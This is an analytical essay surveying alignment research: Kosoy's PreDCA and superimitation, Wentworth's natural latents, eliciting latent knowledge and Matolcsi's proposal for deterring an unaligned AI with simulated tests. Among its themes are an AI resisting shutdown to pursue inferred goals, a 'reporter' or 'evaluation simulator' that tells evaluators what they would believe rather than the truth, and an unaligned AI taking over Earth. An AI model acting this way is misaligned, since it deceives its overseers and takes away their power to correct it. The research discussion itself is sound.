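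The AI looks for agents that it can affect and that can affect it in return within some time *t* of when it first runs. Suppose Alice reads the AI's first message and reacts on camera half a second after it appears. An astronaut on the Moon would need at least 2.6 seconds, because light takes about 1.3 seconds each way. Aliens ten light years away would need at least twenty years. If the designers set *t* to one second, they include Alice and exclude the other two, however powerful the aliens are.

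A colleague at the next desk might also react within a second. To tell Alice from the colleague, Kosoy would compare how much information passes between the AI and each person. Alice reads every symbol that the AI prints, while the colleague sees only a few. Information passing from each person to the AI is harder to compare, because no camera records all the signals in Alice's brain.

Only Alice as she was before the AI existed counts as the user. Otherwise the AI could give her a drug that makes her care only about taking it, and then satisfy her easily. The framework treats an agent as a program, so the AI can still consider what the earlier Alice would have wanted in situations she never encountered. Altering Alice later would not affect those wants, and the AI has no reward signal to seize.

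A critic worried that this would lock the future into the values and quirks people happen to have now. Kosoy doesn't consider this a meaningful concern. If Alice wants later generations to make their own decisions, the AI serves that wish too. But if she lacks the wish, or the AI fails to infer it, nothing else in the scheme supplies it.

### Inferring what the user wants

Both finding agents and inferring their goals require a measure of how well a program pursues a given goal. Let G be a program, G* the policy it actually follows, and ⌈G⌉ the boundary through which it receives inputs and produces actions. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. For a utility function U, Kosoy defines

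$$g(G\mid U)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\left[U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^{*})\right]$$

Here π is a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ and substituted for G's own. The probability is the chance that this random policy does at least as well by U as G does. If one random policy in a thousand does at least as well, *g* is about 10 bits, and if one in a million does, it is about 20.

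Almost any behaviour is perfect by some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. The AI therefore also penalises long utility functions:

$$P(U)\propto\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\left[U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\ge U(\lceil G\rceil,G^{*})\right]}$$

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. With base-2 logarithms, the right-hand side is 2 to the power of *g* − K(U). The difference *g* − K(U) also measures how much of an agent G is. Many programs would produce the behaviour the AI has observed, and the AI takes the one with the highest difference as its model of the user.

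Suppose Alice chooses between a red fruit and a green fruit twenty times, with their positions randomized, and takes the red one eighteen times. The table compares three explanations of her choices. The description lengths are illustrative, and every sequence of left and right is assumed to be equally likely.

| Utility function | K(U) | Random policies that do as well | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
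| Take red fruit | 8 bits | 211 in 1,048,576 | 19.4 |
| Make exactly these twenty choices | 25 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.03 |
| Nothing matters | 2 bits | All of them | 0.25 |

A liking for red fruit gets almost 99% of the weight, even though Alice took two green ones. The method doesn't assume that people pursue their goals perfectly.

It can still go wrong over a longer record. If Alice keeps making mistakes a tenth of the time, the red-fruit explanation gains only about half a bit of *g* per choice, while a utility function that rewards her exact behaviour gains a full bit. A reader pointed out that once a person has taken more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the best explanation might be that they want to act exactly as that brain would. If the description takes a billion bits, this happens after about two billion choices.

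The problem comes from treating all sequences of actions as equally likely. If ξ favours simple policies instead, a random policy matches a billion-bit brain with probability at least about 2^(−1,000,000,000). The contrived function can then gain at most about a billion bits, which is roughly the number needed to describe it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on a measure of this kind, and such functions typically fail under it.

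It is less certain whether the right function succeeds. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must agree in a technical sense. The conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks other versions may be true. For people, who are far from ideal, she expects some ambiguity to remain and suspects the AI could resolve it arbitrarily or by avoiding risk.

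### One hypothesis with a simulator and one without

Suppose the earlier agent, which served its simulators by an expected value of 7 to 3, follows PreDCA instead. In its first hypothesis, with probability 0.3, its precursors are Alice, her colleagues and a cat. In its second, with probability 0.7, they also include a simulator who started the program. As before, serving Alice is worth 10 only if the first hypothesis is true, and serving the simulator is worth 10 only if the second is true.

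The AI classifies the simulator as malign and discards the second hypothesis. Serving Alice is now worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and serving the simulator is worth nothing. The AI may still think it is more likely to be in a simulation, but it no longer lets that possibility affect its choice. If it is in the simulation, it acts as though the copy of Alice there were the real one.

The classifier doesn't need to catch every simulator when the odds are this close. Suppose the simulation hypotheses it misses hold a fraction *m* of the total weight of simulations. Serving the simulators is then worth 0.7 × *m* × 10, which exceeds 3 only if *m* is more than about 0.43. But if simulations have a probability of 0.999999, the AI will serve the simulators if *m* exceeds about one in a million. If simulations are 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the real world, no classifier based on a rough model of humans could be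 good enough. Describing the world from outside must therefore remove most of the simulators' advantage before the classifier is applied.

If several hypotheses remain, each with its own user, the AI has to combine the users' utility functions. These need a common scale, as Alice's and the contractor's did. Kosoy suggests normalising them or holding a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its probability.

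### Why the AI and its user might come to agree

Kosoy later concluded that the classifier might be unnecessary. Her reason is a conjecture modelled on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which holds that two people with the same prior can't disagree about the probability of an event if their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. AIXI-like agents don't share a prior in the required sense, because each defines its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, but agents that describe the world from outside could share one.

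Kosoy conjectures that two agents in the same universe would converge on compatible beliefs, even if translating one's viewpoint into the other's were very complicated. The conjecture assumes that neither agent has a privileged place in the universe, that they start with similar priors, and that each can see what the other sees. They may also need similar utility functions.

Suppose a simulation deceives the AI indefinitely while the AI works with Alice every day. Alice answers questions, notices mistakes and changes her mind, so the simulation has to compute how she would respond to whatever the AI does, which requires simulating her in detail. The simulated Alice sees much the same evidence as the AI, so if the AI finds the simulation plausible, she should find it plausible too. The AI's pointer would still pick her out, because she is the person in close contact with the AI there as well.

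If this is right, the only deceptive hypotheses simulators can offer the AI are ones that Alice should also believe and in which the AI still serves her. The AI might become certain that it is in a simulation and still not work for the simulators.

Kosoy hasn't proved the conjecture, and she points out two difficulties. The simulators might use a coarse model of Alice that is good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The reasoning would also be partly circular if the theorem required the AI and Alice to have similar utility functions, because the AI gets its utility function by identifying Alice. She hopes this circularity can be resolved favourably, as mathematicians have done for some pairs of programs in which each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

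Timing is also a difficulty, because a guarantee that beliefs eventually converge would not rule out a serious mistake before then. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described simulators whose one false prediction is that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with another program. Once the AI has replaced itself, finding out that the prediction was false doesn't help. A useful theorem would have to show that the AI and Alice agree before the AI does anything irreversible.

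### Simulators who imitate the user

A critic of PreDCA asked what would happen if the simulators made themselves closer to the AI than Alice is. They could slow the simulation down, read each of the AI's outputs as soon as it appeared and respond through tiny changes in the AI's surroundings. If the user is whoever exchanges information with the AI fastest, the simulators would count as the user instead of Alice. Kosoy had already acknowledged that a cleverly arranged simulation might make a malign agent the user.

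She replied that the AI should count everyone whose response time is under a threshold as a possible user, and discard any hypothesis that contains more than one possible user or none. Suppose the threshold is one second, Alice responds in half a second, and the simulators respond in a thousandth of a second. Both qualify, so the AI discards the hypothesis. The designers must make sure that only Alice qualifies in the real world, because if her colleague can also respond within a second, the AI will discard the true hypothesis.

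The critic suggested that the simulators could delay Alice until she fell outside the threshold. Kosoy answered that the simulation must match what the AI would observe in reality, or the AI will detect it. The simulation therefore has to compute the AI's response to Alice's response to the AI, without making that exchange noticeably slower. It could still slightly delay details that the AI hasn't yet measured, but a few extra milliseconds would leave Alice well within the threshold.

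The coarse model of Alice is more dangerous here. If she doesn't count as an agent and the simulators do, the only user in the hypothesis is the wrong one. Kosoy called this a more concerning problem and gave two possible answers, which are only suggestions so far. The AI could accept coarse agents as candidates, or anything able to imitate Alice closely enough may already be an agent with similar aims.

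The same critic doubted that a classifier could be reliable. A rough model of humans may exclude obvious aliens, but the AI searches an enormous space of hypotheses, and some simulators will resemble humans in whatever ways the classifier checks. Kosoy had already listed the classifier among PreDCA's weaknesses. She had no concrete plan for building one and thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

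By the time she answered the critic, she no longer thought the model of humans was needed. She also denied that a great variety of attacks makes defence impossible. Some cryptographic protocols resist every attack of a certain kind, however many there are, as long as stated assumptions hold. PreDCA doesn't have such a guarantee yet, so the critic's doubt about filtering out bad hypotheses one by one still applies.

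Another reader suggested that a hostile process might arise in the part of the AI that updates its hypotheses, rather than inside a hypothesis. It could then select hypotheses that model Alice slightly wrongly in ways that matter. Kosoy said the AI would need a learning algorithm with a proof, or at least good reason to believe, that it converges on the right hypothesis. PreDCA's safety therefore depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet found.

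Kosoy almost entirely accepts a last criticism, that once the AI is confident it has found its user, it will defer to her only as far as the utility function it has inferred recommends. If Alice tries to switch it off because it has misunderstood her, it may resist in order to pursue what it thinks she wants. Many researchers therefore want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is hard to define and build because it isn't an especially natural concept. She hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reveal mistakes, and that designers could combine PreDCA with a rule against causing catastrophes through ignorance. Both safeguards would have to work before the AI was confident enough to act on its own.

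### Superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents a successor to PreDCA called physicalist superimitation. A superimitator pursues the same goals as a person but is much better at achieving them, whereas an ordinary imitator behaves as the person does. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and picks out the user by the short, tight causal loop between the user and the AI early in the AI's history. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one. Otherwise, it infers the user's utility function from the time before the AI could influence the user. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses.

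The proposal no longer sorts precursors into benign and malign, and the user is a single person. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader. She also suggests a refinement in which the AI infers each possible user's beliefs and then finds a bargain between the users. Users in different hypotheses could then gain from trades that a simple average would miss.

Inferring a person's goals from behaviour makes it hard for an AI to do better than the person. The inference becomes exact only as the person approaches perfect performance, when there is nothing left to improve. With a less capable person, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the AI's greater skill. Kosoy's preferred solution is to give the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on the inference, such as the ability to run calculations the person couldn't.

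She also changes the standard for judging the AI's beliefs. By her criterion, an AI is aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs, updated on any further evidence the AI has. She uses the user's beliefs, even though they may contain mistakes, because a person choosing an AI can only judge it by their own beliefs. An AI that started from very different ones would look like a bad choice to them, and might adopt a simulation hypothesis that they would never have accepted.

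The criterion matters if people don't see themselves as an ordinary part of the physical world. Kosoy points out that humanity took a long time to accept that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. If people do reason from a privileged viewpoint, she would let the AI give that privilege to the user instead of to itself. Such an AI could come to believe a simulation hypothesis because of how the user's inputs are described, but the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. By her criterion this isn't a failure of alignment, though that is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks the simulation argument is wrong.

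Physicalist superimitation was still informal in 2023. Kosoy has since renamed the underlying framework "formal computational realism", which is closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy, and the scheme "computational superimitation" to match. She aims for a design that people could prove to be aligned under realistic assumptions. She was fairly optimistic that her research programme would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

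More recent work has focused on the foundations. One paper listed on Kosoy's Alignment Forum page is about learners that may give several answers at once, and another is about decisions under models that leave some probabilities open. The second is relevant to the framework's sets of distributions, but neither is about identifying a user. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a February 2025 call for interest in a mentorship programme and a January 2026 call for applicants to work with her at PIBBSS, a research organisation. According to a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, there are more open problems than people to work on them, and the number of competent researchers is still the bottleneck.

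## The view that the right concepts survive a change of ontology

An AI that has correctly identified Alice as its user still has to work out what she wants, and she thinks about what she wants using her own concepts. Suppose she wants the old oak outside her office to survive. She never thinks about its molecules, but the AI's model of the street may contain molecules and nothing that corresponds to an oak. Some researchers hope such gaps will be rare. They think many human concepts are so useful for prediction that any good learner will form them, so a goal about trees could survive even if much else in the AI's model changed.

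### Values depend on things people infer

People infer an oak from light and sound rather than observing it directly. A quantity that a model infers in this way is a latent variable. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, and that this makes those values hard for an AI to serve even if the human is a perfect reasoner.

He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't happen to show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. Another world's pictures include news photographs of mass graves, so the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned what raises the person's estimate of how good the world is, rather than what makes the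 world good.

The obvious correction is to have the AI serve the real thing, whatever the person believes about it, but this leaves it unclear what the AI should do if that thing doesn't exist. For example, a person might want actual ghosts to be happy, and not settle for merely believing that they are, when there may be no ghosts.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. But someone from a premodern society might have no way to think about genetic engineering, let alone predict its effects. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their behaviour depends only on their own estimates and doesn't show how much they care for strangers whose lives they can't affect.

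If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will be poor, but if it plans with its own, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

He doubts that "ghost" corresponds to anything, but is more hopeful about "tree". The same pattern recurs in trees all over the Earth, and a learner can find out something about the rest by examining one. An alien with a very different model could notice this too, because using the pattern would improve its predictions.

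### When a concept must carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be certain that another learner's model contains its concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both learners can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in Alice's model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

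The left-hand condition, mediation, means that once Alice knows Λ, she learns nothing more about X₂ by observing X₁. The right-hand condition, redundancy, means that either part of the world alone is enough to determine Λ. *H* measures the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about the exact movements in one portion from those in a distant portion. If the designer of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent had pointed to the quantity that separate portions of the gas share, rather than to moving atoms, the agent could have looked for the same quantity in its quantum model.

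The theorem assumes that Alice and the AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has latent variables that fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice can then be certain that the AI's latent variables, whatever they are, determine her latent variable Λ if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, Alice can read it from either X₁ or X₂, so it is information they share, and the AI's latent variables must contain all such information. Conversely, the AI could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, or X₂, so Alice can be certain only if each alone determines Λ.

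Suppose a jeweller cuts a stone in half and sends the halves to two laboratories. The stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass. Each laboratory reports the material, in blue or black ink chosen at random. The material is a natural latent, because either report reveals it and the reports are otherwise independent. An AI that uses the whole first report, material and ink, as its latent variable can still recover the material from it. But suppose Alice cares about both the material and the ink in the first report. The second report doesn't reveal that ink, so her variable isn't a natural latent. An AI whose only latent variable is the material would predict both reports just as well, but that variable wouldn't determine the ink.

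The result weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If each laboratory misidentifies 1% of stones, a single report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the material. The theorem then implies that the AI's variables leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible one. At a 10% error rate, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar case, in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the more common side, and flips it 1,000 times more. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the coin's bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits.

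Natural latents don't always exist. If a stone is in a box that nobody can ever examine, its material isn't a natural latent, because no observation reveals it. The theory therefore can't break the tie between diamond and glass that defeated de Blanc's method. The theorem also covers only the parts of the world that Alice and the AI agree about, but people want AI systems partly because they predict better than people do. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

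### What separately trained models share

Most experiments on real learners concern the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks with different training data and purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which models come to use similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the encodings also converge. If the strong version were true, researchers who found the concept "diamond" in one model could more easily find it in the next.

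In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that models share. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects and measured how similarly each model represented every pair. They then split each model's similarities into 50 dimensions, one of which might group animals and another red things. They scored each dimension on how well it reappeared in the other models, where 0 meant no better than chance and 1 meant a perfect match.

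The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs on the same model typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of the achievable score. People recruited online looked at the pictures that ranked highest on 1,059 representative dimensions. They couldn't make sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Among the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures by the kind of thing they showed, sometimes combined with its appearance. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

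This supports Wentworth's view for everyday objects, since the concepts that models share tend to be ones that people understand. But the unshared dimensions accounted for as much of each model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. A model may have the concept "animal" and rely equally on distinctions that other models lack and people can't interpret.

Shared structure might also let an AI translate between two models without any examples of matching concepts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using models that turn text into lists of numbers. They trained a translator on one model's lists for a million short texts and the other model's lists for a million different texts, so it never saw the same text in both forms. As with de Blanc's maps, translating a list into the other model and back had to give roughly the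 original list. The translator also had to preserve the similarities between texts. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the target model was the right text.

| Translation | Familiar text, before translating | Familiar text, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
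| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that the method can find a correspondence that isn't visible in the raw numbers. GTE and Stella already matched, so their perfect score is less impressive. Accuracy fell sharply for many pairs on the medical records, which differ from the training text. An AI that has just changed its picture of the world may have a similar problem, because it needs the translation most for cases unlike those it learned from.

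Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when nothing else changes. Correcting for this removed most of the overall convergence. Models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 204 pairs of models, whose agreement weakened as the test became stricter.

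In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), trained language models scored 0.612 for similarity, while networks with random settings scored 0.864. A high score on that measure may therefore reflect a shared design rather than shared knowledge. Mahner and colleagues' measure is less open to this objection, because untrained networks scored close to zero on it.

Evidence on meaning is also mixed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered together in three of four language models, but true synonyms did so in only one. This is more consistent with models having learned which words appear together than with their sharing a deeper grasp of meaning. However, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied systems that predict how a scene will change, which are closer to the planning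 agents in this debate. For several pairs of these systems, a simple mapping from one to the other preserved the ability to plan.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two AI systems might converge on the same distinction even if no adequate human description of it exists. None of these experiments tests whether a single learner's goal survives a change of ontology, which is the case that matters most for a value-pointing scheme.

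### Making the model readable

Even if the AI's model contains Alice's concept, someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't supply it. They say that learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Designers could make this easier by restricting the form of the AI's hypotheses. Arbital's page on ontology identification discusses replacing AIXI's arbitrary programs with causal models, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which list variables and specify how each depends on others from one moment to the next. These networks can represent any program with limited memory, so the AI loses little generality, and unlike arbitrary programs, they show what causes what.

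The designers could then show the AI pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as the cause of those pictures. But a picture has many causes, including the camera, the lamp and the photographer. If the designers vary the cameras and lamps, no single camera or lamp is common to all the pictures, but the decision to photograph diamonds still is. The designers could also describe the structure they expect to find, such as things that each bond to four others of the same kind. A program that recognised this structure could search the AI's model again whenever the model changed, without being told in advance that diamonds are, for example, category 803,844.

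This fails if the chosen form has no simple way to describe the world. The AI may then represent the world as a machine that simulates some other program, as AIXI-atomic did, and if it traced the pictures back to their cause, it would arrive at the machine. Distant simulators could also make themselves the most likely cause of the pictures, as they could with keystrokes.

### Training a translator

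Designers might prefer to leave the AI's model alone and train the AI to answer questions about what the model contains. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center and called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it. The AI's model may represent the theft, but the people see nothing wrong. The people want a "reporter", a program that reads the model and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the model represents into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give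 the same answers whenever the camera can be trusted, but after the theft the second would still answer that the diamond is in the vault.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this problem in mathematical form. They describe the AI's environment as a causal diagram that includes the AI's answer and its score. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the AI considers most likely. In one example, an AI reads weather reports with measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and the developers ask whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't base the AI's score on it directly.

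They say that a training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if

$$\Pi^{*}_{\sigma}(U)=\Pi^{*}_{\sigma}(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

S is the set of situations available for training, each with its own probabilities, and Π* is the set of policies that are optimal for a given utility function in situation σ. Under this condition, an agent that pursues U perfectly and one that pursues Ũ perfectly can behave identically throughout training but may behave very differently afterwards.

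Suppose an AI judges whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer marks answers about 1,000 programs without a mistake, an honest AI that always knows the truth scores 1,000. So does an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the engineer would believe. After training, both are given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest AI says the program is incorrect, but the simulator says it is correct.

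If the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, and ten of the 1,000 programs have it, the honest AI scores 990 and the simulator still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means finding the best policy for the training score in every situation. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm, because the AI can't gain by imitating them.

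Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome, so although the developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, training might still usually work.

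The other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier. The AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and every question refers clearly to one of them. The AI is never wrong about what it observes, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The proof about predictable mistakes also requires that the AI's answers affect only its score.

Friedl and colleagues therefore set ontology mismatch aside, and the problem remains. An AI may have exactly Alice's concept of a diamond and also a concept of what Alice would call a diamond. Both could be natural concepts that any good learner would form. Demski's bridge-building AI faced the same choice between bridges and things people had labelled as bridges.

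The paper offers no solution, but its assumptions suggest that it would help to know the AI's own estimate of whether a program is correct. Developers who could read this estimate could reward answers that matched it, which would distinguish two agents that behave alike. Friedl and colleagues mention such feedback as future work. But developers would first need to know which part of the AI holds the estimate, so they would need a pointer into its model.

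Developers could also add training cases on which the two goals disagree. For example, they could plant bugs that an ordinary engineer would miss and mark the answers themselves. An AI that imitated the engineer would lose points, but one that imitated somebody who knew about the planted bugs would not. To remove the ambiguity, the developers would have to cover every kind of case in which their own marking could go wrong. Better instruments sometimes help, as when Johann Galle used a telescope in 1846 to observe Neptune, which astronomers had until then only inferred to exist.

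Another way out would be to learn that training favours honest agents over simulators that score equally well, perhaps because honest agents are simpler. But training could instead favour simulators, because an honest reporter may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model, which could take a longer program than imitating a person.

### Extending a concept cautiously

Stuart Armstrong accepts that the known cases may not settle how a concept applies to new ones. Under his proposal, concept extrapolation, the AI should list the different ways of extending a concept when features that used to occur together no longer do. It should then either act cautiously or ask people which extension they meant.

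Suppose an AI that makes diamonds learns about isotopes, and its examples don't show whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as diamond. It gives a probability of 0.95 to "any carbon counts" and 0.05 to "only carbon-12 counts". Plan A would make 90 tonnes of carbon-12 diamond, and plan B would make 100 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond. Plan B has the higher expected yield of diamond, 95 tonnes to 90. A cautious AI that judged each plan by its worst case would choose plan A, because plan B might produce nothing of value.

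This protects the designers only if the list includes the meaning they had in mind. In the vault, the AI would have to consider both "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond". It must also recognise when a concept no longer applies. One reply to the Alignment Research Center's report imagines surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Turning the dog around is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. To know which changes matter, the AI seems to need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

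The same reply describes a method that never wrongly answers "yes" and can always settle at least one new case. Its designers could add that case to the examples and run the method again. If they could repeat this indefinitely, a small set of examples would eventually settle every question, including ones that seem to depend on human values. The reply calls this implausible but does not prove it impossible. One reader answered that the process might stop at a limited set of clear cases. Another suggested that the AI could leave the rest unresolved and choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe.

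### Asking the programmers

When the AI is unsure what its goal refers to, it could ask the programmers who wrote the goal. Arbital recommends this when several things in the AI's model match a description, especially if they would lead to different plans. The AI shouldn't just average over the matches as though one of them were the true meaning, because the programmers can often tell it which one they meant.

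But "the programmers" is also part of the goal. Suppose the designers defined programmers as certain bodies made of classical atoms, and the AI then adopts quantum physics. It no longer knows what "carbon" refers to, so it decides to ask the programmers. But its new model contains no classical bodies, so it doesn't know what "programmer" refers to either, and it can't settle that by asking them. A rule to ask someone else would also need a pointer to that person.

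The designers could end this regress by giving the AI a pointer to its programmers that doesn't depend on physics, such as "whoever typed these messages". This pointer identifies the programmers by their causal role, so simulators may fit the description too. The AI could instead ask its programmers before it gives up its old model, while its old definition of them still picks out the right people. It would then need to notice in advance that a change was coming, and to translate that definition correctly before anything else. An AI that recodes its model many times a day might not recognise which changes required a question.

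The AI must also be able to ask a question the programmers understand. If its new concepts don't correspond to any of theirs, the programmers are like the premodern person asked to approve genetic engineering, and may answer confidently without knowing what they have agreed to.

### A shared concept also fits simulated people

Even if these difficulties have solutions and the AI's concept of a human matches Alice's exactly, a simulated Alice who thinks and behaves like the real one fits that concept just as well. A natural latent captures a pattern in what learners observe, and a sufficiently accurate simulation reproduces that pattern. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can therefore help an AI recognise humans after a change of ontology, but not distinguish real humans from simulated ones.

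The concept "human" still gives some protection that "whoever wrote your code" doesn't, because alien simulators may have written the AI's code but aren't human. In a simulation, an AI with the goal of helping humans would try to help the simulated Alice, roughly as its designers would want it to help the real one.

The simulators can exploit this concern for her. Suppose the AI, like the earlier agent that served its simulators, puts the odds that it is simulated at 7 to 3. In the real world, only plan A helps anyone, but the simulators will treat the simulated humans well only if the AI chooses plan B. If the stakes are equal in both cases, the AI chooses plan B, which helps no one if the AI is in the real world.

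The AI made no mistake about what a human is. Making the concept of a human more precise wouldn't change the choice, because the real and simulated people differ only in where they are. The designers could tell the AI to count only humans in a universe with certain physics, or only the human who exchanges messages with it, but these additions come from the other schemes and have the same weaknesses.

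## The view that doubt about being simulated protects people

Simulators can draw an AI with the right goal away from the people it should serve. But if designers give a powerful AI the wrong goal, its doubt about being simulated could protect people. Such an AI might otherwise destroy humanity just to use the Earth's resources. It might spare people in case it is in a test whose makers reward kindness, since leaving them one planet would be a small sacrifice for an AI that could take over much of the universe.

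### A test that rewards kindness

Matolcsi (2024) gives a detailed version of this argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's 2014 "Hail Mary" proposal is a related way to choose an AI's goal, whereas Matolcsi's argument is about an AI whose designers got its goal wrong.

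If people build a superintelligence that shares their aims and come to control much of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to use a small part of it to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever an AI with the wrong goals takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch how it treats the humans there. To pass the test, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave the humans alone, and change its own code so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.

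If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it at best gets a server to run on.

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips takes over the real Earth and can't rule out that this is the test. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. Later it may conclude that its world is real, because no simulator would bother to compute all the galaxies it has reached. By then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

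An AI that only wants to survive has even more reason to cooperate. Matolcsi would have the simulators ask it to hand power to a successor that serves people and protects the old AI. The simulators would guarantee survival to an AI that did so, give a 50% chance of survival to one that only spared people, and at most a 25% chance to one that did neither.

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had criticised earlier versions of the idea, argues that people don't know how to tell even a willing AI what they want. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what its simulators would reward, much as it learned in training to predict what people would approve of. Leaving people alone is also easier to describe than an ideal future. In effect, the AI points itself at whatever its most likely simulators reward, and people are safe only if those simulators care about them.

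### When sparing people pays

An AI that tries to maximise something, such as the number of paperclips, should spare people if

$$p_K R_K>p_0\,C+p_H R_H$$

Here *p* with subscript K is the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose makers reward it for sparing people, and R with subscript K is that reward. *p* with subscript 0 is the probability that the AI's world is real, and C is what the AI would lose there by sparing people. The last term covers simulators who would reward the AI only if it killed people. The calculation gives no value to resources inside a simulation, and simulators who are indifferent to people don't affect the choice.

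The table uses Matolcsi's payment of ten planets and cost of one planet. The probabilities are illustrative, and every case assumes a 0.5 chance that the world is real.

| Case | Chance of simulators who reward sparing people | Chance of simulators who reward killing them | Expected gain from sparing people | Expected loss from sparing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only kind simulators matter | 0.2 | 0 | 2 planets | 0.5 planets |
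| Kind simulators are rare | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 planets | 0.5 planets |
| Hostile simulators pay as much | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 planets | 2.5 planets |

The AI spares people only in the first case.

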